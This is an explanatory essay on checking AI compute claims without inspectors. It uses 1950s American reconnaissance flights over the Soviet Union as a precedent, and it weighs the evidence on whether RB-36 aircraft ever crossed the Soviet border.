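# RB-36 and U-2 reconnaissance of the Soviet Union as a precedent for checking AI compute claims without inspectors

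## What would it mean to check a claim about AI compute without inspectors?

In the 1950s the United States photographed Soviet airfields, factories and missile sites from aircraft because the Soviet government would not let American inspectors visit them. The best known was the U-2, a high-flying jet that the Central Intelligence Agency flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1960. Some accounts add the RB-36, the camera-carrying version of a large American bomber, but writers disagree about whether it ever crossed the Soviet border. Satellites later replaced the aircraft, and watching from above became an accepted way for each of two hostile states to check whether the other was keeping its treaties.

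Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a similar problem. Developers build the most capable AI systems in large halls full of specialised chips, and states and companies make statements about how many halls there are, how powerful they are and what runs in them. Much may come to depend on whether these statements are true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones while taking seriously "the challenges of verifying compliance". Satellite images and measurements of heat and electricity use might help to verify compliance where inspectors cannot go.

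### Counting compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into training and running AI models, or the capacity to do that work. The unit of work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a computation is measured in FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed.

AI chips carry out many of these steps at once. The H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second in the number format common in training. Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts express their capacity in H100-equivalents. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the roughly 800,000 Google-designed TPU chips that the manufacturer Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million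 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with electricity and cooling. Its IT power is the electricity that the computers draw. A meter at the site's boundary will read somewhat higher because it also counts cooling and other losses. One H100 chip can draw about 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, and a load of that size is hard to hide.

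The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. A training run is the single long computation in which a model learns from data. The model is first pretrained on text, then trained with reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. The same chips can often do both.

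Lawmakers have written rules that apply once a training run passes a certain size. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule that the government has since dropped. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and leaving the judgement of risk to later tests.

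How long would a run of 10^26 FLOP take? Divide the total by the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the computation actually achieves. With 100,000 H100s and a utilisation of 40 per cent, a plausible figure for a large run:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A million H100-equivalents would finish in about three days. Five thousand would need nineteen months.

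### Four claims, from easy to hard

Before anyone can check a promise such as "responsible AI development", somebody has to restate it as a claim about things that leave traces. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes both Chinese and Western researchers, treats this as a separate task. For compute, four kinds of claim matter most, and each is harder to check than the one before.

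The easiest claim to check is that a site exists. If a company announces that it has built a data centre outside a certain town, one good photograph is nearly enough to confirm it. It is far harder to check a claim that no other sites exist. If a state says that it has only five large AI data centres, a checker has to search the whole country, and finding nothing is only as convincing as the search was thorough. Watching the famous developers would not be enough either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the share of the world's AI compute that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2025 at just 20 to 30 per cent.

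A state might also make a claim about capacity, such as that a declared campus holds no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders already publish estimates of this kind. For example, Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. But images of a site don't show the chips, which are indoors, so estimating capacity from the visible building and equipment requires assumptions about which chips are inside.

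A state might also claim that a site is or is not in use. Under an agreement to pause AI training, for example, it might report that it has switched off the machines at a certain campus. A hall of idle chips looks much like a hall of busy ones in an ordinary photograph, so the evidence has to come from heat, electricity use or activity around the building. This kind of claim may matter more than it seems to. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. A full shutdown is crude and expensive, but the checker would not have to tell one kind of computation from another.

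The hardest claim to check is that a particular training run did or did not take place. Suppose a state promises to train nothing above 10^26 FLOP. From outside, a forbidden run may look like inference, or like several permitted runs one after another. The state could also spread the run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. They also expect that it would be difficult to classify what chips are doing from signs such as power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips in total. If we assume in the cheating state's favor that the links between groups don't slow the run, they would finish in the same 29 days as one big site.

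Checking the easier claims can partly substitute for checking the hardest one. If a checker could be sure that a state had only 5,000 H100-equivalents in total, a breach would take nineteen months by the earlier calculation, so the checker could rule out a quick one without examining any computations. The number of chips that factories have made matters because it helps establish that total.

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP may be too high to be worth checking. In December 2026, LessWrong forum member backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited a statement in Kaplan's article that Anthropic's frontier models had mostly used no more than that, and called it very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another member replied that the statement covers most of that year's Claude models, and that the largest may have used more. Even on this milder reading, the ceiling would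 not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A lower ceiling would restrict them, but checkers would then have to look for smaller runs.

### Intelligence and verification

Intelligence is learning what a rival has, while verification is testing a stated claim against an agreed rule. The same photograph can serve both purposes. A picture of a new data centre in a remote province is intelligence, and it becomes evidence of a violation if the state had signed an agreement to list all its data centres and left that one out.

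Verification requires a different standard of proof from intelligence, though. An intelligence estimate can be useful with a wide margin of error, because a planner can prepare for the whole range. A verifier has to determine whether a party has broken an agreed limit, with enough confidence for a government to act on the answer. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) describes verification in arms control as the process by which the parties to an agreement determine whether the behaviour they observe is consistent with its restrictions. Verification can be extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that monitors for nuclear tests. A method can therefore count as verification even if it doesn't use inspectors.

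Panda distinguishes arms control verification from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes inside a country stay civilian, and criticises writers on AI for often conflating the two. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing resembles arms control and is closer to the reconnaissance of the 1950s than a company's promise to its own regulator, which resembles the Agency's case.

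Speed matters as well. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally through reliable warning signs that appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Such early detection is getting harder because the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the record grows tenfold in about two years, and the largest site can complete a run of a given size in a tenth of the time.

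National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check whether other states are complying with a treaty. A state can use them without entering another's territory, and arms treaties have recognised them since 1972. Wasil and colleagues broaden the term to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence, which a government can also use without the suspect's approval. The narrower sense fits the comparison with aerial reconnaissance better.

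By these definitions, the flights of the 1950s were intelligence, because no treaty limited the number of Soviet bombers and Moscow had filed no declaration to check against the photographs.

### Overflights and peripheral flights

American reconnaissance aircraft flew two legally different kinds of mission, of which overflights were the riskier. *The Early Overflights* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) reprints the usual definition of an overflight, by R. Cargill Hall, historian of the agency that runs US spy satellites. Hall defines it as a flight by a government aircraft over another state's territory "in peacetime without that other state's permission" and "expressly on the direction of the head of state". The magazine describes such a flight as essentially an act of war, which only the President could authorise.

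Peripheral flights, which began in 1946, followed Soviet borders and coasts without entering Soviet airspace. They were lawful, and the commander of a military theatre could order them without asking the White House. *Military Overflights over Soviet Union* (2012), a text apparently by Hall, adds that after a Soviet protest in 1948 the State Department told the crews to stay at least forty miles away. Soviet forces still shot down many of these aircraft, most of them over international waters. According to a US Air Force paper released by the U.S. Department of Defense, such flights collected radar and radio signals, photographs and, on occasion, infrared and high-resolution radar readings. But they could not see far inland, and the installations that worried Washington most were often deep in the interior.

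Hall's definition of an overflight is stricter than everyday usage. It excludes flights that strayed across the border by mistake and flights that a commander ordered on his own authority. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force's first recorded overflight was a mission over the Kuril Islands, in the Soviet Far East, on 10 May 1949. But according to the Cold War Museum, President Truman authorised the first overflight in late December 1950. Either these accounts omit an earlier presidential order, or the 1949 mission was an overflight only in the loose sense that an aircraft was over Soviet-held ground. A claim that a certain type of aircraft "flew over the Soviet Union" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which sense they mean.

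A satellite passes directly over a data centre, as a reconnaissance overflight would, but is as legal as a peripheral flight.

### Why keep inspectors out?

Some developers give outsiders access. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. But trade secrets restrict even invited evaluators. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic still redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Inspectors from a rival state would be unlikely to get more access than METR did.

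Theft is another worry, because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training run. There are also military reasons to keep inspectors out. A government may run defence work on the same chips, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries that want to harm a rival. An inspector's notes on a site's layout, power supply and cooling would help an adversary plan an attack.

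*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an earlier case of this problem in arms control, the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three. Inspections gave assurance but also created opportunities for espionage, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

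An AI agreement could likewise limit only what outsiders can see. Daley considers compute fairly promising to monitor because data centres and their power sources are visible, but operators would have to supply the records of what the chips have done, under an agreement that compelled them to. What can an outsider still learn if there is no such agreement, or if the other side refuses access?

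## Did RB-36 aircraft fly over Soviet territory?

The RB-36 was the reconnaissance version of the B-36, a huge bomber with six propeller engines and, on most models, four jets. In the RB-36D, the manufacturer, Convair, turned the forward bomb bay into a pressurised cabin with 14 cameras and a darkroom where a technician could develop film in flight. The second bay held up to 80 flash bombs for night photography, the third could take an extra fuel tank, and the fourth carried radar-jamming equipment. The aircraft could carry up to 23 cameras in all and had a crew of 22, compared with 15 on the bomber.

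The RB-36 could fly about 9,300 miles, stay up for up to 50 hours and climb to around 50,000 feet. Novaya Zemlya, a pair of large islands in the Soviet Arctic, lies about 2,000 miles from eastern England, so a return trip would have used less than half the aircraft's range. The RB-36 could therefore have reached Soviet territory, but whether anyone sent it there is disputed.

### Where the claim comes from

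Popular accounts of the RB-36 say that it flew from England over Soviet Arctic bases starting in 1951, particularly over the nuclear test range on Novaya Zemlya. They also say that it flew from Yokota, an American air base in Japan, starting in late 1952. These accounts usually don't give flight dates, routes or pilots' names.

One source for the Arctic flights is a single line in Frederick Ferrer's study for the Cold War Museum, *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. Ferrer lists RB-36 overflights of Soviet Arctic bases from Sculthorpe, in Norfolk, "starting in 1951", without citing a source. The dates in his list are also unreliable. He puts an RB-47E jet over the Kola Peninsula on 8 May 1953, but Colonel Hal Austin, who commanded that aircraft, dates the flight to 8 May 1954 in the Cold War Museum's *A Cold War RB-47E Over-Flight of the USSR*.

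The Cold War Museum's *91 Strategic Reconnaissance Squadron*, a unit history with contributions from veterans, places the RB-36s at a different English base, Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, and states that they "penetrated the western Soviet Union". It identifies the aircraft at Sculthorpe as RB-45 jets. Visiting detachments moved around, so the disagreement about bases is a smaller problem than the sourcing. For the RB-36 flights, the history cites only *The Unsinkable Aircraft Carrier*, a book about American bases in Britain that the journalist Duncan Campbell published in 1984, long before the Air Force released its main overflight records.

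British crews flew RB-45s from Sculthorpe over the western Soviet Union in April 1952. Other aircraft crossed the Soviet Arctic. Kaden's *The Story of The Soviet Franz Josef Land Overflight* describes one such flight in an RB-50, a propeller aircraft smaller than the RB-36. The claim that RB-36s flew over Soviet territory may have come from someone naming the wrong aircraft for a real mission, but that is only a guess.

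The story's 1951 date is too early for a crew to have photographed a nuclear test range on Novaya Zemlya. The Soviet government decided to build the range in July 1954 and exploded its first nuclear weapon there in September 1955. Either the flights took place several years after 1951, or a later writer added the test range to the story.

According to the Cold War Museum's *91 Strategic Reconnaissance Squadron*, six RB-36s joined the squadron at Yokota in late 1952 to photograph targets in Manchuria, and Ferrer names the same region. Manchuria is in north-eastern China, so these flights, if they took place, would not have been over Soviet territory. They would also not have been overflights in Hall's sense, which applies only in peacetime, because China was then fighting American forces in Korea.

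The evidence for the Yokota flights is also thin. The squadron history cites Larry Davis's *Air War Over Korea* and says the flights remain almost unknown outside the Pentagon because of US-Soviet détente. That explanation stopped making sense when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so the compiler presumably took it from an older text. The Korean War Project's *91st Strategic Reconnaissance Squadron* lists the unit's aircraft as RB-29s, RB-45s and RB-50s, with no RB-36s. However, a short summary might well leave out six visiting aircraft, and the squadron history includes a photograph whose caption identifies RB-36s over Japan.

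### What the RB-36s did in England

Farquhar (2004), in *A Need to Know*, gives a different account of the aircraft in England. A former navigator on reconnaissance aircraft, he wrote this history for the US Air Force's university press entirely from declassified documents. He says the RB-36s were part of Project Roundout, which the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, had begun by January 1951. Its planners expected Soviet forces to overrun Western Europe quickly at the start of a war, so they wanted photographs of places in friendly countries that they might have to bomb to slow the advance.

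Five RB-29s began the work over Germany, Austria, France, Italy and the Low Countries. They made slow progress, and in September 1952 the command sent RB-36s to RAF Fairford, in Gloucestershire, to help. The command forbade the RB-36s to fly within 200 miles of Soviet-controlled territory. If "Soviet-controlled territory" included East Germany and Czechoslovakia, the rule also kept them out of most of West Germany.

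A local history of RAF Fairford, *USAF 1950*, fits this account closely. Four RB-36s arrived from South Dakota on 2 September 1952, and others replaced them in December and again in March 1953. The last of these detachments moved to Lakenheath in April. According to the history, their task was to photograph and radar-map Western Europe. More RB-36s came in the summer of 1954, including 18 that went to Fairford and Upper Heyford for a "special exercise", which the history does not explain. The exercise could have hidden an unrecorded mission, but 18 aircraft seems too conspicuous for that.

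The 200-mile rule would have prevented useful photography of Soviet territory as well as overflight. From 45,000 feet the horizon is roughly 260 miles away, so a camera would view ground 200 miles away at an angle of only about one degree to the surface, through heavy haze.

Flights along the Arctic coast could have been much closer. Farquhar describes RB-29s of the 91st Squadron that photographed Soviet and Chinese borderlands with a 100-inch camera pointing out of the left side. From 25,000 feet, each picture covered ground between about 12 and 25 miles from the aircraft. From 45,000 feet, the same camera would have covered ground between about 22 and 45 miles away. An RB-36 could therefore have photographed a Soviet coastal base without entering Soviet airspace. A crewman who truthfully said he had photographed the base might have led a listener to think he had flown over it.

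### What the lack of records shows

Farquhar investigated the overflight claim and reports that he found "no documentary evidence" for it. He attributes the claim to Jeffrey Richelson's *American Espionage and the Soviet Threat* (1987) and Robert Jackson's *High Cold War* (1998). He gives two other reasons to doubt it, but they are weaker than they look.

His first reason is the testimony of Major General Foster Smith, who handled overflight authorisations on the Air Staff from 1949 to 1951. Smith told Farquhar in 2001 that he knew of no RB-36 overflights in those years. The first wing to receive the RB-36D did not become operational with it until June 1951, so Smith's evidence covers only the first months of the aircraft's service. It counts against the claim that the Arctic flights began in 1951, but it does not cover the later period when RB-36s were at Fairford or, supposedly, at Yokota.

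Farquhar's second reason is that General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command from 1948 to 1957, did not want his newer bombers, including the B-36 and the B-47, to fly where Soviet observers could learn their strengths and weaknesses. Early in 1953 he refused to release B-47s for use in Korea. But he had made an exception in October 1952, when two B-47s flew into Soviet airspace over Siberia after he briefed their crews himself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His reluctance makes an RB-36 overflight less likely but does not rule it out.

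The history of that B-47 mission provides a better argument against the claim, though Farquhar does not use it this way. When President Truman authorised deep overflights in December 1950, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose a modified B-47 for the job. A fire destroyed the aircraft in August 1951, and the mission did not fly until October 1952. If RB-36s had been crossing the Soviet Arctic since 1951, it is unclear why nobody sent one to Siberia during those fourteen months. The planners may have thought the route too dangerous for the RB-36, which was much slower than the B-47. But the delay is easier to understand if no RB-36 overflights were taking place.

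How much we should make of the missing documents depends on how thorough the search could be, as with a claim that a state has no undeclared data centres. Farquhar himself points out large gaps in the files. Many units wrote their histories at the "Secret" level and left out anything "Top Secret", and some of the Top Secret papers on intelligence are still classified. Hall notes in *The First Reconnaissance Overflights of the Soviet Union* that men who flew such missions in the mid-1950s kept quiet about them for 45 years. Smith's memories of overflights in the late 1940s reached Farquhar so late that he called them a new area of inquiry.

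One RB-36 flight could easily be missing from the record because of these gaps, but a regular programme is less likely to be. An RB-36 had a crew of 22, compared with three on an RB-47E, so a dozen missions with different crews would have produced 264 witnesses, in addition to the people who planned the flights and handled the film. By 2001 the government had declassified many overflights and their crews were describing them in public. The popular accounts of the RB-36 still don't name any crew member who says he flew over the Soviet Union.

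Writers who doubt the claim also cite the RB-36's absence from a published list of overflight aircraft, but this is only weak evidence because the list is incomplete. Walter Boyne, a retired Air Force colonel, published it in Air & Space Forces Magazine after a 2001 symposium of overflight participants. It includes the RB-50 and about eight kinds of jet. Boyne gives the RB-50 as an example of the propeller aircraft, and he omits the Navy's Neptune, although the same article describes Neptune flights over the Soviet Far East.

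### Could LeMay have sent them without the President?

According to some popular accounts, RB-36s frequently entered Soviet and Chinese airspace on LeMay's orders. If he could send them without asking the White House, an overflight might have left no record in the President's files, so finding none there would be weak evidence that no overflight took place. If he always needed approval, someone should have recorded the request and the decision.

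Every speaker at the 2001 symposium insisted that LeMay never ordered an overflight without presidential authority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine reports that they were adamant because some journalists had portrayed him as a warmonger trying to start a third world war. Cooke, who flew RB-57 reconnaissance jets, complains of "media insinuations" in his memoir *Heart Throb Pilot* and says most historians now agree that LeMay stayed within his legal authority.

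These men knew how their own missions came about but had little way of knowing about others, because the Air Force told crews as little as possible. Before Austin's flight in 1954, two intelligence officers briefed the three crews separately. Two of the aircraft turned back at the Soviet coast as planned, and their crews were amazed to see Austin fly on. The men therefore can't vouch for every order LeMay gave in nine years.

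The approval procedures of the time are better evidence. According to Hall, from the autumn of 1953 a theatre commander, the Joint Chiefs or the head of the CIA could request an overflight. A group that included the Secretaries of State and Defense reviewed the request, and President Eisenhower made the final decision. An RB-36 mission under these rules should have left records in several offices. The rules lasted until December 1956, so they covered the summer of 1954, when RB-36s were back at Fairford.

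The record is less clear for 1951 and 1952, when most of the RB-36 claims begin. Truman approved particular missions, but the surviving record is incomplete even for flights that certainly took place. Boyne says only that Truman's talks with the British prime minister in December 1950 "apparently" led to the decision to fly joint missions over the Soviet Union. Peripheral flights did not need the President's approval, so LeMay might have been able to send an RB-36 along the Arctic coast without asking him. Sending it across the coast without approval would have broken the rules, and none of the accounts that say he did so cites an order.

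A list of overflights based on Hall's narrow definition would also leave out any flight that LeMay ordered on his own authority. The RB-36's absence from such a list would show that no President is known to have sent one over the Soviet Union, but not that none ever flew there.

In their documented work, the RB-36s in England mapped Western Europe under orders that kept them well away from Soviet territory. Isolated flights across the Soviet border are possible, but no available document or named witness supports them. Frequent flights are unlikely, and the story that RB-36s photographed a nuclear test range on Novaya Zemlya in 1951 is wrong. The RB-45, the B-47 and the U-2 are better precedents for photographing a country without its consent, because historians know who flew them over the Soviet Union and when.

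## What did the documented overflights find before the U-2?

Between 1950 and the summer of 1956, American and British crews flew over the Soviet Union in converted bombers, fighters and patrol aircraft. Western governments feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, so many of the crews had orders to photograph airfields. They gathered fairly good information about bombers, which are large and have to park near long runways. Reconnaissance did far worse in Korea in the autumn of 1950, when it missed Chinese armies that moved at night.

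### Were bombers massing in Siberia?

In the summer of 1952, Americans listening to Soviet shortwave broadcasts learned that large numbers of Tu-4 bombers were gathering at three Arctic airfields, Dikson, Mys Schmidta and Provideniya. The Tu-4 was a close copy of the American B-29. From the Chukotskiy Peninsula, which faces Alaska, it could have reached American cities on a one-way flight. According to *Military Overflights over Soviet Union*, the Pentagon and the CIA asked President Truman for two flights to check. He approved a northern route over the peninsula and rejected a southern one as too dangerous.

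On 15 October Colonel Donald Hillman flew a B-47 jet bomber across the coast near Ambarchik and then east over five target areas at about 40,000 feet. A second B-47 photographed Wrangel Island and waited offshore. Soviet fighters climbed after Hillman too late to catch him. The film showed no massed Tu-4 bombers.

Sources disagree about how much Soviet territory Hillman crossed. Farquhar gives 3,500 miles, *Military Overflights over Soviet Union* about 1,000, and Air & Space Forces Magazine 800. But the magazine and *Military Overflights* both give 3,500 miles as the length of the whole trip, so Farquhar probably mistook the total for the Soviet part. The lower figures also fit the geography better. Ambarchik is about 750 miles from Provideniya, near where Hillman left Soviet territory, and he would have flown somewhat further to pass over all five areas.

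The photographs settled the question only for the places Hillman flew over that day. Dikson is more than 1,600 miles west of Ambarchik, so his flight could not test the report about Dikson. One set of pictures also could not show whether bombers had arrived in the summer and left by October.

Between April and June 1952, a Navy Neptune and an Air Force RB-50 worked as a pair along the Siberian coast. The Neptune flew 15 to 20 miles inland at 15,000 feet and located Soviet radars by their signals. The RB-50 followed at a higher altitude and photographed the sites the Neptune had located. During the Korean War, Captain Mele Vojvodich flew an RF-86 fighter over Manchuria and photographed ten airfields, five of them previously unknown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

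### Radar pictures from British crews

American bombers would probably have attacked at night or through cloud, so their navigators would have needed radar to find the targets. To prepare, reconnaissance crews flew to the targets in peacetime and photographed their radar screens, so that a navigator could later compare the pictures with his own screen. Kennedy explains in *The RAF and its Role in Reconnaissance Missions Over the Soviet Union* that Truman did not want to risk American crews over the western Soviet Union. The United States therefore lent Britain RB-45C jets, which British crews flew in British colours.

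On the night of 17 April 1952, three of these aircraft entered Soviet airspace at the same time, over the Baltic states, Belorussia and Ukraine. Soviet fighters failed to find them in the dark, and the crews brought back radar pictures of long-range bomber bases. Kennedy puts one route around Moscow instead of Belorussia, although the aircraft could have passed over both.

The unit repeated the mission on 28 April 1954 along nearly the same routes. Near Kiev, Squadron Leader John Crampton saw anti-aircraft shells bursting about 200 yards ahead, at exactly his altitude. He turned for home and photographed the targets he could reach on the way. The other two crews completed their routes.

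Unlike Hillman, who was checking for signs of an attack, the British crews were gathering what bombers would need to destroy Soviet bases. According to a memorandum to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, the radar pictures would support a strike on the bomber bases early in a war.

*Military Overflights over Soviet Union* reports that a British Canberra jet flew from West Germany in August 1953 to photograph the missile range at Kapustin Yar, near Stalingrad, but brought back only blurred pictures because Soviet fighters hit the aircraft and the damage made it vibrate. The account calls this mission Project Robin. Kennedy agrees that the RAF flew over Kapustin Yar, but he describes Project Robin as long-range photography from friendly airspace, so the details of the 1953 flight are less certain than those of the RB-45C missions.

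### Jet bombers near Murmansk

By 1954 Western leaders had begun to worry about the M-4 jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison. From the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of the Soviet Union, it could have taken a short route over the Pole to American targets. On 8 May Captain Hal Austin flew an RB-47E, the reconnaissance version of the B-47, over the peninsula in daylight. He had orders to photograph nine airfields along a route of about 600 miles from Murmansk to Arkhangelsk and Onega.

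Austin's pictures showed no long-range bombers on the Kola Peninsula. They were stronger evidence than Hillman's because the sky was clear and Austin's route covered many airfields in one region, but they showed those airfields on only one day.

General LeMay also wanted to know whether MiG-17 fighters had reached the area. Austin's account for the Cold War Museum suggests they had, since he says the fighters that attacked him were MiG-17s. One shell went through the left wing and knocked out the intercom.

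Other pilots had worse weather. Cooke recalls that cloud hid all but one of his targets on a 1956 mission over Eastern Europe. He abandoned another mission because his aircraft was leaving a visible vapour trail as he reached the border.

### Project HOMERUN

The largest operation, Project HOMERUN, ran from Thule, Greenland, between 21 March and 10 May 1956. It was meant to find out what air defences and forces the Soviet Union had along 3,500 miles of Arctic coast. It used sixteen RB-47Es with cameras and five RB-47Hs that recorded radar and radio signals. Brown, in *Project Home Run Operations*, counts one of the five as a spare. About 28 tankers refuelled the reconnaissance planes over the Pole.

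The crews found few radar stations or air bases, and Soviet fighters tried to intercept them only three or four times. They also mapped Novaya Zemlya and its nuclear test site. According to the RB-36 story, American crews photographed the area in 1951.

HOMERUN's total was 156 missions. Planners counted each flight over the Pole as one mission, however many aircraft took part, so the total understates how many times an aircraft crossed the border. Most missions went only a few miles inside Soviet territory, so far fewer than 156 were deep flights.

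On 6 May six RB-47Es flew together from Ambarchik to Anadyr, in the far north-east. LeMay later described sending his whole reconnaissance force over Vladivostok, which is more than 2,000 miles from Anadyr. A copy of Hall's article released in 2017 by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, treats LeMay's account as a mistake, which suggests that even a commander's memory of where his aircraft went can be unreliable.

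HOMERUN followed a less successful attempt to photograph the Soviet interior without pilots. In early 1956 the Strategic Air Command launched 516 camera balloons to drift across the country and recovered 44 of them.

### Reading the Noril'sk photographs

On 14 April 1956, three of the HOMERUN aircraft photographed Noril'sk, a closed city built around nickel smelters. Westerners knew that it existed but had never seen it. Hall's *The 14 April 1956 Overflight of Noril'sk, U.S.S.R* reprints some of the pictures and places the city about 200 miles north of the Arctic Circle. In an earlier account, Hall wrote that only one aircraft made the flight and wrongly placed Noril'sk just south of the Circle.

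The crews flew at 40,000 feet and used lenses with focal lengths of 6 and 36 inches. Focal length is roughly the distance from the lens to the film. If the camera points straight down, the scale of a photograph is the focal length divided by the height above the ground. Six inches is half a foot, so for the shorter lens:

0.5 ÷ 40,000 = 1/80,000

One millimetre on the film therefore represents 80 metres on the ground. The 36-inch lens gives a scale of about 1/13,300, so a millimetre represents only 13 metres. But the longer lens covers less ground. On film nine inches wide, the size Cooke's mapping camera used, the 6-inch lens would cover a strip about 11 miles across and the 36-inch lens a strip less than two miles across. An interpreter could find the smelters in the wide picture and then study them in the detailed one.

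Hall's earlier version calls the 36-inch camera oblique, meaning tilted, while his later one calls it vertical. This affects measurement because the scale of a tilted photograph changes across the image, so dividing altitude by focal length no longer gives one scale for the whole photograph.

A photograph taken from directly overhead shows the length and width of a building but not its height. Interpreters can work out the height from the shadow, so planners timed the flight to arrive just after noon, when the low Arctic sun would cast long shadows on the snow. The rule is:

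height = length of shadow × tangent of the sun's elevation

The elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon, which anyone can calculate from the date, time and latitude. At Noril'sk at noon on 14 April it is about 30 degrees. A chimney 100 metres tall would cast a shadow of 100 ÷ tan 30°, or 173 metres. That shadow would be about 2 millimetres long on film from the 6-inch lens and 13 millimetres on film from the 36-inch lens.

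An interpreter reverses this calculation, working out the height from the length of the shadow. If he misreads that length by a tenth of a millimetre on the photograph, his estimate of the height will be wrong by nearly 5 metres with the shorter lens but by less than 1 metre with the longer one. Small errors in the recorded time matter little around noon, because the sun is only about a fifth of a degree lower half an hour before or after it.

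The method depends on level ground and a clear shadow. Farquhar reports that in Korea, fires from bombing distorted the shadows in night photographs, and interpreters found the pictures hard to use.

The Noril'sk pictures also showed signs of activity in the city. Smoke was rising from the coal-fired smelters, so they were operating that day. The smoke was blowing in the opposite direction from the soot and ash deposited on the snow, so Hall concludes that the wind that day was the reverse of the usual one. Because the soot had built up over a longer period, it was a rough record of past activity as well as past weather.

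At the power plant, pipes ran out into a frozen lake, and steam rose along the line where they released warm water. A plant that makes electricity from steam must shed a lot of waste heat, so the steam over the lake was good evidence that the plant was running. To estimate its electrical output, an interpreter would also have needed to know how much water came out and how warm it was. The pictures could not show how much nickel the smelters produced, either.

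Hall identifies the nickel company's headquarters by its shadow and prints a 2003 photograph of the same building from the ground, which an interpreter in 1956 would not have had for comparison.

### How reconnaissance missed the Chinese armies in Korea

In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command were fighting in North Korea, near the Chinese border. Large Chinese armies crossed into the country undetected from the air and attacked on 25 November. Farquhar traces this reconnaissance failure to several causes that made one another worse.

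The Chinese troops moved mostly at night and camouflaged themselves well, so the occasional daytime photographs from American aircraft did not show their movements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also forbidden crews to cross the Chinese or Soviet frontiers. A few flights photographed Manchuria anyway, but the rule limited what crews could learn about forces gathering there.

Much of the film also went unexamined because there were too few trained photo interpreters. The air force in the region doubled its intelligence staff within a week of the outbreak of war, but the newcomers had no intelligence experience. When the commander asked Washington for more interpreters in December, Washington replied that the supply at home had mostly run out.

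American commanders believed that Moscow controlled China's actions and would not let it enter the war alone. Reports that crews had seen nothing seemed to confirm this. Because the commanders were not worried about China, they assigned few people to look for Chinese troops. Military leaders also discounted diplomatic signals that China was about to intervene.

How much a report of "nothing seen" should have reassured commanders depended on how likely reconnaissance was to detect an army. If a commander thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a large army has crossed the border, and reconnaissance would detect it nine times in ten, a blank result should lower his estimate to about 4 per cent. If reconnaissance would detect it only one time in ten, his estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the second case is closer to Korea.

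Bombers were easier to check for than soldiers because analysts knew what they looked like and roughly where they would have to be. Hillman and Austin also flew to answer a specific question, whereas in Korea hardly anyone was asking whether Chinese troops had already arrived.

### What the flights cost

No aircraft were lost on the overflights of the Soviet Union described here, although Soviet fighters hit two. Flights along the borders were much deadlier. Farquhar cites a count of 35 American reconnaissance aircraft shot down between 1946 and 1961, with more than 100 airmen lost.

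One of these aircraft was a Navy Privateer that Soviet fighters shot down over the Baltic on 8 April 1950, killing its crew of ten. The Soviet government said an American B-29 had flown 21 kilometres into Soviet territory and opened fire. The Navy replied that the aircraft was an unarmed patrol plane with standing orders to stay at least 20 miles from the coast. The Navy did not mention that the crew was on a secret mission to record radar signals. Truman suspended such flights for 30 days, then let them resume under stricter rules.

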